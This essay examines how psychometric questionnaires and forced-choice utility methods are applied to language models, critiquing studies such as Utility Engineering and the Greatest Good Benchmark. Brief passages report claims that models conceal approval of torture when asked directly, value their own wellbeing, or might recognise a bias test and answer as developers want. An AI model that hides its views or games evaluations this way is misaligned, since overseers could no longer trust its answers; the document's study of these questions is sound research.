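In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) gave the Oxford scale to 15 language models. They wrote six versions of the instructions, some with the answer options reversed, because models are sensitive to how options are presented. Each model answered every item ten times per version. The researchers then compared the models' averages with those of the 282 people in Kahane and colleagues' second sample.

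| Models' average compared with people's | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly higher | 10 models | 1 model |
| Not significantly different | 2 models | 1 model |
| Significantly lower | 2 models | 9 models |
| Discarded as inconsistent | 1 model | 4 models |

Marraffini and colleagues tested 15 models on two subscales and discarded 5 of the 30 results. In these cases, a model might strongly agree with a statement on one occasion and strongly disagree with it on another. They chose the cut-off by looking at a histogram, so a slightly different one might have excluded more or fewer results.

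The paper concludes that most models reject instrumental harm and endorse impartial beneficence, a combination it calls an "artificial" morality that matches neither the public nor any established theory. The rejection of harm is the more convincing result. On impartial beneficence, GPT-4 scored 3.64, almost the same as the public's 3.65, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus scored about 3.1. The high scores came mostly from smaller or older models. Some people also show this combination, with 67 of the 282 scoring high on impartial beneficence and low on instrumental harm.

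To check that the results didn't depend on the nine original statements, Marraffini and colleagues had GPT-4 draft more and experts vet them, which produced 90 new ones. For each of nine models, the average on the new statements was within one point of the average on the old ones, on a seven-point scale. Several of the differences between models and people are smaller than that. No human sample has answered the new statements, so they can't show how models compare with people.

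Newer models show much the same pattern. In April 2026, Shao, Tao and colleagues gave nine models the Oxford scale and six other questionnaires in Chinese and English (*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*). Most models, including GPT-5.4, combined high impartial beneficence with low instrumental harm. But differences between a model's answers in the two languages are hard to interpret, because Oshiro and colleagues found that the scale's items group differently for Chinese and English speakers.

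Shao and colleagues also counted the items that models failed to answer, which made up 13% of the total. The rate ranged from 2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Models nearly always answered the items on instrumental harm but left 27% of those on loyalty and 22% of those on purity unanswered, perhaps because a model has no country to be loyal to and no body to keep pure. These rates understate the models' reluctance because the researchers asked a question up to five times and kept the first valid answer. A model that refused four times and then picked a number counts as having answered.

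Consistent answers don't make a scale valid for models, as Shao and colleagues acknowledge. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested this with 17 models and questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. Small changes in wording made little difference, but reversing the order of the answer options made the models much less consistent. More importantly, the scores didn't match what the models did in realistic tasks. If the Moral Foundations Questionnaire were valid for models, those that scored higher on its authority items would have been more likely to advise people against defying authority, but overall the questionnaire did not predict the models' advice.

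Jung and colleagues did not test the Oxford scale, and their tasks may partly explain their result. A model could consistently hold that authority matters and still advise someone to stand up to a bad manager. But until someone shows that a model's Oxford scores predict how it treats people in practice, it is safer to regard the scores as a record of its answers to nine statements.

Some researchers also depart from the scale's design. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) uses only the first six items, to match the number of dilemmas in another test. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) still describes a model's willingness to sacrifice someone in a dilemma as utilitarian, the label that Kahane and colleagues had urged psychologists to abandon.

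### A scale next to a question about AI futures

Suppose a researcher asks people whether an AI should build homes around the other 99% of the stars it can reach, and also gives them the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. The researcher finds that support for expansion correlates at 0.3 with impartial beneficence and not at all with instrumental harm.

This would suggest that the answers about the stars weren't pure noise, and that supporters tend to be people who feel obliged to help strangers rather than people comfortable causing harm. It would also give the researcher a reason to look for a moral premise behind the answers.

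The correlation wouldn't show what that premise is. Impartial people might favor expansion because they think more happy lives make the universe better, because they want a refuge for people on Earth, or because they assume the new homes would go to the poor. Religious people also score slightly higher on impartial beneficence, and some may believe that God wants humanity to multiply. If the question about the stars used an agree/disagree format, agreement bias could produce some of the correlation.

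A correlation between impartial beneficence and support for expansion also would not reveal any particular person's reasons. If the correlation were 0.3 and both scores followed a normal distribution, about 60% of people in the top half on impartial beneficence would also be in the top half on support for expansion. An AI system that inferred a user's views on space expansion from their willingness to donate a kidney would often be wrong.

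Finding no correlation would be even less informative. Measurement error shrinks correlations according to

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the scale × reliability of the question).

If the subscale's reliability is 0.6 and the single question's is 0.5, a true correlation of 0.5 appears as 0.27, and a perfect correlation appears as 0.55. A small survey could easily miss a modest relationship. A total score could also hide two relationships that cancel out, as it did for the environment.

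The order of the questions also matters, because reading nine statements about torture, kidneys and collateral damage first may change people's answers about the stars. A researcher can measure this effect by randomizing the order, but needs enough respondents to compare the two groups.

It is also hard to find enough respondents when studying language models. Correlations across people need hundreds of individuals, whereas a study of models may include 15, several from the same company and trained in similar ways. Asking each model the same questions a thousand times would give a more precise average for that model, but it would not add models to compare.

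## Premises in questionnaires put to language models

Some researchers give language models scales designed for people, as in the Greatest Good Benchmark. Others infer a model's ranking of outcomes from its choices between thousands of pairs. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 23 models and concluded that language models develop coherent value systems as they grow larger. They also calculated exchange rates, such as how many American lives a model would trade for one Japanese life. Calculating such figures from answers of "A" or "B" requires several premises, which the models had no way to object to.

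### From forced choices to exchange rates

The method has five steps:

1. Write a list of outcomes. The main list has 500, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid that devastates the Earth.
2. Show the model two outcomes, x and y, as Option A and Option B. The prompt calls them observations about the state of the world, asks which implied state the model would prefer, and demands only "A" or "B" in reply.
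3. Ask 20 times, 10 times in each order, and record the share of answers that favor x.
4. Fit a random-utility model, which places all the outcomes on one scale.
5. Check whether the fitted utilities predict the answers for pairs that played no part in the fitting.

A list of 500 outcomes has 124,750 possible pairs. Mazeika and colleagues asked about roughly 9,000 of them, concentrating on pairs that looked close in utility and on outcomes the model had seldom compared.

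In the fitted model, the utility of an outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with standard deviation σ. The model picks x whenever the utility of x happens to come out higher, which has the probability

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the means are 1 and 0.5 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(0.71), so the model should pick x 76% of the time. Fitting means adjusting every μ and σ until such predictions match the recorded shares as closely as possible. The gap between two utilities therefore reflects how consistently the model picks one outcome over the other, and may have little to do with how much better that outcome is.

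For exchange rates, the outcomes are quantities, such as N people from a certain country saved from a terminal illness. Mazeika and colleagues fit a curve to the utilities for each good X:

U_X(N) = a_X · ln(N) + b_X.

The constant b_X is the utility of a single unit, and a_X describes how fast utility grows with the number of units. On this curve, every doubling adds the same utility, so going from 1 life to 2 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The exchange rate between two goods is the ratio of quantities that have equal utility.

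As an invented example, suppose a model's curve for saving N people is 0.5 · ln(N) in country A and 0.4 · ln(N) + 0.8 in country B.

| People saved in B | Utility | People saved in A with the same utility | Lives in A per life in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1.72 | 31 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 2.64 | 197 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.56 | 1,244 | 1.2 |

A headline giving the model's exchange rate as five lives in A for one in B would be right only about the first row. A single exchange rate describes the whole table only if both curves have the same slope a. The rate is then exp((b_B − b_A)/a), which is very sensitive to a. With a gap of 0.5 between b_B and b_A, the rate is 2.7 if a is 0.5, about 12 if a is 0.2, and about 22,000 if a is 0.05.

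An extreme exchange rate can therefore come from a model that slightly favours one group and whose answers barely depend on the numbers. People who would pay about the same to save 2,000 or 200,000 birds are similarly insensitive to numbers. The first version of the paper also has a chart of exchange rates between the wellbeing of named individuals, and one of the rates is 6.4 × 10²¹. That figure probably reflects a nearly flat curve rather than a trade the model would ever make.

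### Which premises the fit supports

A good fit is evidence for some of the premises behind an exchange rate, while the method simply imposes others.

| Premise | What the method does | What a good fit shows |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of outcomes is comparable | Imposes it by allowing only "A" or "B" | That the answers are consistent |
| One scale covers all goods | Fits one scale, then tests it on new pairs | That one ranking predicts most answers to this kind of prompt |
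| Quantities trade smoothly | Fits a smooth curve and drops goods that fit badly | That the premise holds roughly for the goods that remain |
| The model takes the scenario at face value | Assumes it | Nothing |

#### Comparability

In the NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues compare OpenAI's GPT-4o with a simulated respondent that flips a coin. On average, GPT-4o gave 90.3% of its answers about a pair to the option it chose more often, compared with 58.7% for the coin flipper. The coin flipper scores above 50% because 20 flips usually don't split evenly. So GPT-4o was rarely answering at random. But a respondent who thinks two goods can't be compared could still answer consistently, for example by always choosing the one that involves money.

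When models had no clear preference, they often chose the same letter regardless of the order of the options. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" when "A" was $3,000 and "B" was a car, and again when the two were swapped. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, and they have some evidence for it. GPT-4o consistently took the money when it rose to $10,000 and the car when the money fell to $1,000. Across many models, the fitted utilities also predicted new answers better when responses were averaged over both orders.

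The example doesn't distinguish indifference from incomparability, though. Someone exactly indifferent between a car and $3,000 should prefer $3,010 to the car. Someone who can't compare the two precisely would still have no preference after such a small increase. Both would prefer $10,000 to the car.

The distinction between refusing to rank options and valuing them equally matters more when the options are human lives. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the fitting and counts any reply that isn't a clear choice as half a vote for each option. This scoring makes a model that refuses to rank the members of two religions look like one that values them equally. But if the choice were between saving 11 members of one religion and 10 of the other, a model that values them equally should save the 11, while a model that refuses to rank them would decline again.

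#### One scale

The test could have refuted this premise, but the results mostly supported it. GPT-4o's fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of its majority choices on new pairs, compared with 50.3% for the coin flipper. GPT-4o also seldom preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. The paper reports a probability of about 2.5% for such cycles, compared with 33% for the coin flipper. Some of this success may come from easy pairs such as the asteroid and the kayak, since almost any ranking would put the asteroid lower.

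The fit shows that a scale works for one kind of prompt. Using the same scale elsewhere assumes that it still applies. Mazeika and colleagues checked this for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini by translating the prompts, changing the labels, rewording the question and inserting long passages about software bugs. The utilities stayed highly correlated. However, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) finds that a model's ranking of countries shifts with its deployment context, the setting in which it is used. Perhaps a new deployment context changes a model's idea of its role, while a passage about software doesn't.

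High correlations are also weak evidence that exchange rates are stable. The utilities range from about −3 to 3. If a curve has a slope of 0.2, a utility shift of 0.46 is enough to multiply an exchange rate by ten, but it would barely change a correlation across hundreds of outcomes.

Some values, such as strict moral prohibitions, don't fit on a scale. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a utility can represent such a prohibition only if it is infinite. A model that follows the rule "never choose who lives by nationality" has no exchange rate between nationalities, but a forced choice will produce one.

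#### Smooth quantities

Mazeika and colleagues report that logarithmic curves often fit the utilities very well. They left out goods whose fitting error exceeded a threshold, so their exchange-rate charts can't show how often the premise failed. A critic who reran their code found that the fitted utility of $600,000 was sometimes higher than that of $800,000. The critic attributed this to noise in the fitting, because models choose the larger sum when asked directly. But an error in one utility also distorts any exchange rate calculated from it.

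Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested the related premise that a model which prefers A to B will still prefer A when A has more of what makes it attractive. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote three weaker and three stronger variants of each, forming ladders of seven steps. After discarding ladders whose order was disputable, they had models compare each step of the remaining 100 with 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison if its tendency to choose the ladder's outcome never fell as that outcome got stronger.

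| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

This test is strict, because a single small dip anywhere fails it. A model that put the seven steps in random order, without ties, would pass once in 5,040 comparisons, so even the smallest model was far from random. Still, with reasoning switched off, the largest model failed more often than it passed. It also did worse than the middle one, which doesn't fit the claim that coherence grows with scale. The ladders vary how good or bad something is, such as the severity of an event. Ajayi and colleagues dropped outcomes that could vary only in number, so their results are weak evidence about whether models respond sensibly to the difference between 10 lives and 100.

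#### Face value

A model that misreads a scenario the same way every time will give consistent answers, and the fitted utilities will predict them well. In the NeurIPS version, Mazeika and colleagues list a problem of this kind among the study's limitations. The prompt doesn't specify what the world is otherwise like, so each model can fill in its own assumptions. A model that assumes cancer already has a cure may assign low utility to news of a cure. They say they found little distortion in practice.

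### The dispute over the value of lives

The most widely discussed result is that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 lives in the United States for 1 in Japan. Nigeria ranked first of 11 countries and the United States last. A revised version of *Utility Engineering* adds that GPT-4o would trade about 10 Christian lives for one atheist life. When asked directly, GPT-4o may deny valuing any country's people more, and Mazeika and colleagues conclude that its choices reveal values that direct questions miss.

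Readers of the paper objected that "willing to trade" suggests more than the experiment tested. The phrase could mean that GPT-4o would recommend sacrificing ten Americans for one Japanese person in a war, weight charities that way, or tolerate more deaths among American workers if it ran a company. Researchers could simulate each of these situations, but the experiment consisted only of short hypothetical questions. Mazeika replied that hypothetical preferences matter too, because it is worrying if someone says they hate the people of a certain country, even without evidence that they would hurt anyone.

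That is a good reason to study the answers, but only if the model understood the question as the researchers did. The critic who had rerun the code doubted that it had. Asked to choose between a Muslim's recovery from a terminal illness and $30, GPT-4o-mini picked the money 68% of the time when the options were presented in one order. Its explanation cited the money's tangible benefit and showed no recognition that the person would die as a result. The critic suggested that the model had treated the options as two pieces of news, in which case the $30 might be the more welcome surprise because people recover from illnesses every day.

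Mazeika tried the same prompt and got the life-saving answer every time. When the critic tried again, the results switched between choosing the money about 60% of the time and choosing the life about 90% of the time. Mazeika also pointed out that the models ranked almost all sums of money below almost all saved lives, so this confusion could hardly explain the exchange rates between countries.

The critic's next experiment, which is harder to answer, reworded the prompt. In the original, Option A might be that 600 Christians survive, and Option B that 500 Muslims do. The reworded version adds to each option that the other group dies. The exchange rates depend on the models already reading the options this way, so the addition should only make the question clearer. Yet GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini then showed much weaker preferences between religions and between nationalities, although the rates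 still weren't exactly 1 to 1. Mazeika agreed that the paper should have been clearer about whether the options exclude each other, but argued that the two prompts describe different states of the world and that the original already implied a choice between the groups. Perhaps the explicit mention of deaths led the models to value lives more equally. Whatever the reason, a figure of 10 to 1 depends on how the choice is worded.

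The label a question uses for a group can also change the result. A blogger who applied a similar method to newer models found that, among several categories related to immigration, Claude Haiku 4.5 put the highest value on saving "undocumented immigrants" and almost the lowest on saving "illegal aliens". The two phrases describe largely the same people, so an analyst could report that the model places a relatively high or low value on their lives, depending on the phrase used. The model seems to respond to the attitude each phrase conveys.

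The word "you" causes a similar problem. Mazeika and colleagues call GPT-4o selfish because it valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's. In a smaller test, the critic found that GPT-4o-mini valued extra years of healthy life much more for "you" than for "You (an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture)". If the model doesn't assume "you" means an AI, a preference for "you" isn't evidence that the AI is selfish.

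In the same discussion, Mazeika wrote that the paper would soon include results showing that "adding reasoning tokens brings the exchange rates much closer to 1". (Reasoning tokens are the text that a model produces while working towards an answer.) Mazeika likened the rates without reasoning to people's quick judgments and the rates with reasoning to their considered ones. The NeurIPS version, published later in 2025, does not include these results and repeats the claim about 10 American lives. Mazeika's comment is therefore the only evidence that reasoning affects the exchange rates in this way, though the effect is plausible given the gains from reasoning that Ajayi and colleagues found.

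If Mazeika is right, the published rates describe snap answers. One commenter argued that any AI making decisions about life and death would surely reason first. Another replied that hospitals and armies might prefer faster models when time is short. Rates near 1 after reasoning would not prove that a model values everyone equally, because it might have recognized a test of bias and given the answer its developers would want.

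### Letting models stay neutral

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a forced choice affects models' answers by giving them the option not to choose. The study covered 24 models and 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and justice. Each model first compared the values in the abstract and then chose between actions in 3,000 written dilemmas that set the values against each other. Following earlier work, the researchers call the abstract answers "stated" preferences and the choices in dilemmas "revealed" ones, although in both cases the model is only answering questions. They then calculated how well the two rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

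| Abstract comparisons | Dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely, about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| "Equal" and "depends" allowed | Forced choice | Higher for most models, about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| "Equal" and "depends" allowed | "Equal" and "depends" allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

When models could stay neutral in the abstract comparisons, even the most decisive one did so 48% of the time, and some did so every time. The rankings use only the decisive answers, so weak or arbitrary ones no longer count, which explains the improvement in the second row. In the third row, many models were also neutral about most of the dilemmas, leaving too few decisive answers for a reliable ranking.

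Mahajan and colleagues conclude that forced choices often hide uncertainty or indifference. But a neutral answer doesn't always mean that a model has no preference. Developers train models to be careful about moral controversies, so "depends" may be a habit of caution. It may also be the correct answer, because whether privacy matters more than protecting someone depends on whose privacy it is and what the danger is. A question that asks which matters more in general has the hidden premise that values can be ranked in the abstract.

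Other evidence suggests that the format itself shapes the answers, so asking more often may not make up for the lack of a way to decline the choice. Mahajan and colleagues claim that forced choices between two options make answers highly sensitive to framing. They cite Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell's *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), which argues that tests of which culture's values a model shares are unreliable. A model that appears to share one country's values on such a test may not appear to share them in a different format.

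Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking as an instruction before the dilemmas. If the ranking described values the model was trying to follow, the reminder should have brought its choices closer to the ranking. It rarely did, and agreement fell for the Claude models.

### Cosmic norms as an answer option

Forced choices about the far future can impose more unusual premises. In 2026, a researcher tested how models respond to Nick Bostrom's idea that a superintelligence might owe some deference to a "cosmic host". This is a set of advanced civilizations, or perhaps beings who run our world as a simulation, whose norms apply far beyond Earth. They may never have communicated with each other, but each might work out what similar reasoners elsewhere would agree to and act on it, expecting the others to do the same.

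The researcher had language models write 30 scenarios based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. Each offered a choice between promoting human welfare, reducing suffering, and following the presumed cosmic norms. The researcher left a fourth, "proceduralist" option out of the evaluations. Models answered with no special instructions and again after reading a "constitution", a statement of values written on the assumption that a cosmic host has a 10% or 90% chance of existing.

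Without a constitution, Claude Opus 4.6 chose human welfare 53% of the time, reducing suffering 40% and cosmic norms 7%. GPT-5.4 mostly favored reducing suffering. Gemini 3 Pro chose cosmic norms 18% of the time, and that share rose by 17 percentage points with the 90% constitution. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro shifted by 12 points and Opus 4.6 by only 3. Most of these results come from three runs through the scenarios, so a change of 3 points is about one scenario in 30.

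The option set presupposes that there are cosmic norms and that an AI could act on them. One model might reject the option of acting on them because it gives the cosmic host almost no chance of existing, and another on the view that humans owe nothing to distant civilizations even if they exist. Both models would look "human-centered". The constitutions address the first reason by stipulating a probability that the host exists, but this works only if the model uses that probability.

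The options also overlap. In one scenario, a reasoning version of the model Qwen3 with the 90% constitution chose to prevent suffering because tolerating torture "would normalise treating suffering as acceptable collateral damage" and so destroy the basis for cosmic cooperation. The answer counts as a vote for reducing suffering, but the model's argument appeals to cosmic norms, so an analyst who inferred its deepest priority from the choice would be wrong.

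Leaving out the fourth option gives no suitable answer to respondents who care mainly about how a decision is made. A respondent who thinks people should deliberate and vote before any AI settles such questions would still have to name a goal for the AI. If that respondent picks human welfare as the nearest substitute, the results overstate support for a human-centered future. Restoring the option would show how many answers change.

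It is also unclear why the models' answers shifted. The 90% constitution encouraged cosmic cooperation but gave strict priority to preventing severe suffering, and in some scenarios that priority steered models away from the cosmic option. A different constitution, which mentioned neither the cosmos nor human welfare and only described principles for choosing policies that similar agents could share, shifted Gemini 3.1 Pro by 26 points. The researcher notes that this text also lacked the rule about suffering. The larger shift could therefore come from the reasoning the text encouraged or from the missing rule.

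### Counting statements instead of approving them

Researchers who suspect that people are hiding an opinion sometimes use a list experiment. One random group reads a list of harmless statements, and another reads the same list plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, so nobody has to say directly that they agree with the sensitive one. If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.3, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement. This works if the extra statement doesn't change how people judge the others and if people report their counts honestly.

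*Hidden Topics* (Chupilkin, 2026) used the method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5. The basic list has two true statements, such as that dolphins are mammals, and two false ones, such as that the Earth is flat. The sensitive statements are that torture, mass surveillance, discrimination or a first nuclear strike "can sometimes be justified". Each model answered 100 times with a sensitive statement and 100 times without it.

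| Model | Approval implied by the lists | Approval when asked yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | All four | None |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | All four | Mass surveillance |
| GPT-5 | Mass surveillance | Mass surveillance |

As a check, Chupilkin added the statement that the Sun rises in the west. The counts didn't change, so the models weren't reporting higher numbers just because the lists were longer.

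Chupilkin attributes the gap between the columns to approval that models conceal when asked directly, while cautioning that models don't have beliefs in the human sense. But this list would conceal approval poorly. Anyone who knows basic science agrees with exactly two of the four harmless statements, so an answer of "3" reveals agreement with the remaining statement. In surveys of people, the harmless statements should be ones on which respondents differ. A model that was strategically hiding its approval of torture could have seen this and answered "2".

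A simpler explanation is that the list changes the task. Among statements about dolphins and the shape of the Earth, "torture can sometimes be justified" may look like a claim to judge as literally true or false, and one extreme case is enough to make it true. When asked separately, it sounds like a request for endorsement. The Sun statement can't rule this out, because it is false on any reading. A better check would be a harmless statement that is true only in some cases, such as "Breaking a promise can sometimes be justified."

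### Where models resemble human respondents

Language models show several of the effects that make human surveys hard to interpret, including sensitivity to the order of options. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to choose "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favored "B". Mazeika and colleagues found that such effects become rarer in larger models.

People and language models also judge an amount differently when they see it next to others. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), models rated outcomes in a stock-trading task. When a model saw one outcome at a time, its ratings rose with the amounts, but by less and less. The ratings were closer to proportional to the amounts when the model could also see earlier ratings or other outcomes. The people who valued 2,000 and 200,000 birds about equally had likewise seen only one number each. An analyst who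 asks a model about one population size at a time could therefore mistake an effect of the question format for a view that value is bounded.

In the same task, both main models rated gains more strongly than equal losses, whereas people tend to give losses more weight. When the models had to choose, they took the option with the higher average payoff at least 99% of the time in most conditions, which is far more consistent than human gamblers are. Yet the models' ratings and choices implied different attitudes to money, so constructed preferences are as much of a concern for models as they were for the gamblers in Las Vegas.

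| Change to the survey | Effect on people | Effect on models |
|---|---|---|
| Offering a neutral answer or "no opinion" | Fewer people gave opinions on obscure or invented laws | Between 48% and 100% of abstract comparisons became neutral |
| More thought before answering | Preferences moved somewhat towards larger total happiness | Choices became more consistent, and exchange rates moved towards 1 by Mazeika's account |
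| Asking the same question again | People may remember their answer or get tired | Separate runs have no memory of each other |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the people and the models answered different questions. To measure whether an effect carries over, a researcher would have to randomly assign the same wordings to both groups and compare how much their answers change.

The last row affects how to read sample sizes. Chupilkin points out that 100 answers from one model are 100 draws from the same source, not 100 respondents.

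A model can also answer as someone else. When Mazeika and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to respond as various American politicians, the utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, but those of the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. Without such an instruction, the model answers in its default character. Reporting those answers as the model's values assumes that the model will still answer in this character when a developer gives it a different role.

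## How to bring premises into the open

Survey researchers have several ways of finding out which premises led to an answer, and each suits a different kind of premise.

| Method | What the researcher does | Premise it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive interview | Asks a few people how they understood a question and reached their answer | One that the research team shares and therefore hasn't noticed |
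| Open-ended reasons | Asks respondents why they answered as they did | That people chose an option for the reason the analyst has in mind |
| Split-ballot experiment | Gives random groups different wordings | That two wordings mean the same to respondents |
| Reversed items | Also asks about the apparent opposite | That someone who accepts one statement rejects the other |
| Vignettes | Changes one fact in a scenario at random | That answers depend on that fact |
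| Option to reject the question | Lets people say they can't or won't choose | That every respondent accepts the question's terms |

### Six methods at work

In a cognitive interview, a researcher tries a question on a few people before the main survey and asks them to think aloud or put the question in their own words. In the 1990s, Gordon Willis and Susan Schechter tested whether problems found this way also matter in full-size surveys. One of their questions was how much time people spend on strenuous physical activity on a typical day, which presupposes that they do some. Inactive people seemed reluctant to answer "none". Willis and Schechter predicted that more people would report no activity if they were first asked whether they did any, and the field results matched their prediction.

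AI researchers seldom involve respondents this early. In *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 44 papers with public surveys about AI and found that 38 reported no feedback from participants at the design stage, though some researchers may have tested their questions without mentioning it. Eleven papers had no authors from the countries they studied, so their teams were less likely to notice a premise that seems odd there.

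A badly designed survey can also give wrong results for one group while the overall figures look fine. Tahaei and colleagues cite British health surveys in which one agency put the smoking rate of Bangladeshi women at 1% and another put it at 6%, though the agencies' results for the majority population showed no such discrepancy. As a remedy, they propose writing surveys with the people whose views the surveys are about.

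A dozen interviews are too few to show how common a reading is, so a researcher can also put an open question about reasons in the survey itself. In the survey for MacAskill's book, 75 people strongly agreed that they hope humanity will spread to other solar systems. Their most common reasons were wonder and discovery (35), survival (28) and more room (14). Only one mentioned that more people would get to exist, although all of them had just read a passage in favor of larger populations. Others may have had this reason without writing it down, but an analyst who counted all 75 as supporters of the total view would have direct evidence for only one of them.

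Split-ballot experiments can reveal differences that respondents couldn't report, because each person sees only one version of a question. In a classic example Donald Rugg published in 1941, 62% of Americans said the United States should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% of a similar group said it should forbid them. Not allowing a speech means forbidding it, so whether a majority favored a ban depended on the verb. Some changes of wording make little difference, though. When researchers asked 2,000 US adults whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" should be carefully managed, the three groups gave much the same answers.

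The same researchers asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid an AI arms race. The answers were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05, although one might expect people who want one not to want the other. Perhaps many people want both, or perhaps a habit of agreeing with statements hid a real opposition between the two. Either way, an analyst shouldn't infer the answer to one question from the answer to the other.

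Responses to vignettes, which are short descriptions of a case, have been checked against real votes. Some Swiss towns used to vote on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto (2015) described invented applicants to survey respondents, varied facts such as the country of origin, and compared how these facts affected the survey answers and the real votes. In the best version of the survey, the effects were within about two percentage points of those in the votes on average. Nobody has voted on the distant future, so vignettes about it can show which facts change people's answers, but not whether those facts would change their decisions.

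Options to reject the question are useful because people who answer "no" may be declining to judge. In *Vegetation Management in Ontario's Forests*, Johnson, Satterfield and colleagues (1995) asked members of the public whether forest managers should control unwanted plants after replanting a logged area. Of the 79 people who said no, 16 then chose the explanation that they didn't know enough to decide. Without that option, an analyst would have counted them as opponents.

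### What people mean by truthfulness

Open answers can also show that people who use the same word want different things. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyzed 1,500 answers from PRISM, whose participants had described in two to five sentences how an AI should always behave. Truthfulness was the most popular request, at 49%, and no other value exceeded 23%. But those who explained what they meant by truth had different ideas of it. The right-hand column below gives hypothetical examples of what each idea would require of an AI asked whether digital minds can suffer.

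| What people asked for | What the AI would have to do |
|---|---|
| Facts, without bias or politics | Say little, since the facts don't settle the matter |
| All sides, so that users can decide | Present the main theories and leave it there |
| Reliable sources or expert consensus | Report what most specialists think |
| Science, peer review or fact-checking | Rely on published studies |
| Truth even when it is unpopular | State the likeliest answer, whoever objects |

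Most of the 49% used only words like "factual" or "accurate", so we don't know which of these they would want. A developer who trains a model to be "truthful" because half the public asked for it assumes that they all asked for the same thing.

People disagreed on some other subjects. About 15% mentioned how human-like an AI should be, and of these, 57% wanted it to seem human, 33% didn't, and the rest had mixed feelings. Some answers contained conditions, for example that an AI should never sound human unless someone asks it to. A rater who can only choose the better of two replies can't express such a condition.

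The open question also influenced the answers. It mentioned professional help and storytelling as situations in which an AI might behave differently, and respondents often brought up these two. People also tend not to mention what they take for granted, so 49% is not an estimate of how many care about truth. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale had a second person independently code a tenth of the answers, and the two coders' agreement was 0.49, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Another pair of coders could therefore have arrived at somewhat different percentages.

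They also checked 50 of the participants' conversations with AI models. Twelve included factual claims, nine of these had at least one error, and in two cases the participant preferred the reply with the most mistakes. Two cases are very few, but they illustrate how someone can want truthfulness and still choose a less accurate reply. Inferring what people value from the replies they choose assumes that they can tell which reply has it.

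### Redesigning one question

Suppose a draft questionnaire contains the question "Should AI fill the unused universe with happy lives, or leave it empty?" The first step is to list the question's premises and, for each one, name someone who would reject it.

| Source | Premise | Someone who rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| "Should AI" | The decision is an AI's to make | A person who thinks humans should vote on it |
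| "fill" or "leave" | It is all or nothing | A person who would settle a few stars and wait |
| "unused", "empty" | Untouched stars and planets serve no purpose | A preservationist |
| "happy lives" | The AI can make sure that the lives are happy | A person who distrusts AI, or thinks digital minds feel nothing |
| The analysis | People who say "fill" think that more happy people make a future better | A person who wants a refuge in case Earth becomes uninhabitable |

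Better wording can deal with the first two. A neutral introduction might read: "In the distant future, people are voting on whether to have an AI build homes around a thousand more stars. Nobody lives near these stars, and there is no life there." This wording gives the decision to people, limits it to a tiny part of the universe, and avoids the words "unused", "fill" and "empty".

Respondents disagree about whether more people make a future better and whether untouched planets are worth keeping, so no wording can settle these questions. But the researcher can vary the premises. In a 2×2 design, each respondent reads one randomly chosen sentence from each row below, which makes four versions of the scenario.

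| Premise | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| More happy people make a future better | "If the AI builds the homes, many more people will be born, and they will live good lives." | "The same number of people will be born either way, and their lives will be equally good." |
| Untouched planets are worth keeping | "The AI will use up the planets there as building material." | "The AI will bring its own building material and leave the planets there as they are." |

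Respondents can choose "build the homes", "don't build the homes", "it makes no difference", "I don't know" or "I can't answer the question as it stands". Half the respondents see the first two in reverse order.

How many people does this take? To detect a difference between two shares p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

respondents. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists (80% power). For a shift from 50% to 60%, the formula gives 384, and a slightly more cautious version gives 388, so about 390 people per group is a sensible target. A shift of only 5 points would need about four times as many.

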